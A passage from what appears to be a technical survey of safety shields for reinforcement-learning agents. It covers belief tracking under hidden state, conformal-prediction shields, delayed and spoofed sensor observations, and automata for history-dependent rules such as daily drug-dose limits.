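| Full set of beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 6% / 80% / 14% |

Using history clearly helped in TaxiNet, where the shield without memory kept failures low only by stopping every other run. Tracking the full set of beliefs reduced failures further, but a quarter of runs still failed. Each result comes from 200 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. With the most harmful fixed error rates that a search found within the intervals, the share of TaxiNet runs that finished under the full method fell to 38.5%.

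The method of Carr and colleagues blocked almost every TaxiNet run from the start and left nearly every Obstacle run stuck. Scarbro and Mangal found that it required too much computation on a third task, Refuel. However, they hid more information than the original task did and explored the belief supports one by one. Carr and colleagues used a more efficient solver and finished their version in 6 seconds. Scarbro and Mangal's result therefore does not show that the method itself cannot handle Refuel.

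Shields that used more history did not always do better. On Refuel, a shield that used only the current reading let about 97% of runs finish safely at a low threshold. The shield that used a sampled set of beliefs had no failures at its most cautious setting, but every run got stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues avoid modelling the sensor by using conformal prediction, which turns each reading into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The 95% figure depends on the calibration data resembling what the agent will see later, but the shield itself changes which states the agent visits, and an attacker could change the readings too. They leave a safety guarantee for the resulting system to future work. In a TaxiNet comparison, the conformal shield's safest setting had a failure rate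 of 12.5%, but 85.5% of runs got stuck.

### Delays and attacks on sensors

Tracking possible states also works for delayed observations. *Towards Responsible AI* includes the worst-case delay in the safety game, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state the environment could have reached since the last observation. The thesis tests such shields in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car has to avoid pedestrians and other cars at intersections. As with adding past actions to the state, the guarantee fails if an attacker makes the delay longer than the designer assumed.

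A policy trained to respect safety limits still needs reliable observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which policies that were safe in normal tests broke their limits under attack. Sometimes the reward did not fall, so an operator who watched only the reward would have missed the violations.

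*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve a drone's estimate of its state when an attacker falsifies its sensors, for instance by spoofing GPS. One network learns to represent the drone's state using information about the attack. A second network learns to reproduce that representation from past sensor data alone, so the drone can use this second network in flight. The paper reports better safety than conventional methods, including under unfamiliar attacks. The estimate could be useful to a shield, but there is no proof that it is close to the true state.

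### Rules that depend on the past

Even when nothing is hidden, the safety rule can depend on earlier events. Suppose a machine may give a patient one unit of a drug each hour, up to four units per calendar day. The patient's current condition does not show whether another unit is allowed.

An automaton can keep count. Its state q records how many units the patient has had today, from 0 to 4, and the hour. The designer combines q with the environment's state s, and *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) gives the transition probabilities for the combined process:

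P(⟨s, q⟩, a, ⟨s′, q′⟩) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s′) lists the facts about the new state that matter to the rule, such as whether the patient has just received a dose, and δ is the automaton's update function. The next count depends only on the current count and the latest event, so the combined process has the Markov property if the original environment did. The rule about the whole day becomes a ban on entering any state where the count exceeds four.

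The number of automaton states depends on the rule. The daily limit needs 5 × 24 = 120 states, plus one to show that the rule has been broken. A rolling limit, which applies to any 24-hour period, also requires the automaton to record when each dose was given. There are 10,903 ways to place up to four doses in the previous 23 hours, although an automaton can merge some of them. With 1,000 states for the patient's condition, the combined model has about 120,000 states for the daily limit and up to 11 million for the rolling limit.

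Other rules that depend on a long history take few states to track. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of a place that an agent may not revisit until it has been somewhere else or ten steps have passed. A countdown from ten is enough to track this rule. The valve rule for the water tank needs only six automaton states, which cover two valve positions and up to two more seconds of waiting. Combining these states with the water levels gives a game of 602 states.

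A shield that limits total risk also has to track the risks the agent has already taken. If the probability of an accident during a run must stay below 10%, the shield can allow one action with a 6% risk but not two, because together they carry a risk of 11.6%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields whose decisions depend on the whole history even though the state is visible.

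Counting past events does not reveal a hidden state, and a shield that has to track both can need a great deal of computation. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) points out that the number of belief supports (sets of states the system might be in) grows exponentially with the number of combined states. If the patient has ten possible hidden conditions and the automaton has 120 states, there are 1,200 combined states and about 2¹²⁰⁰ belief supports. But if the machine gives every dose itself, it always knows the count, so the shield needs to track only the set of possible conditions and one known count, which gives about 123,000 cases. If a nurse also gave doses by hand, the count would be uncertain again, and an attacker who hid one of those doses from the machine could make the machine exceed the dose limit.

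### When nobody has written the rule down

Sometimes the designer has examples of safe and unsafe runs but no exact rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a model on labelled runs to predict safety from the current state, the action and a summary of the past. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the estimated share of safe runs above a chosen level. In the paper's experiments, a policy without the summary could not fully comply with a history-dependent rule.

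A model of the environment may be missing as well. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn a probabilistic model from the agent's experience and use it to build a shield that looks a limited number of steps ahead. They contrast this with *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which also learns a model during use but assumes that the environment is deterministic.

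A learned rule or model can be wrong where the data are sparse, so these methods are less certain than a shield built from a correct model. If no patient in the data received more than three units in a day, the data cannot show whether a fifth unit is dangerous.
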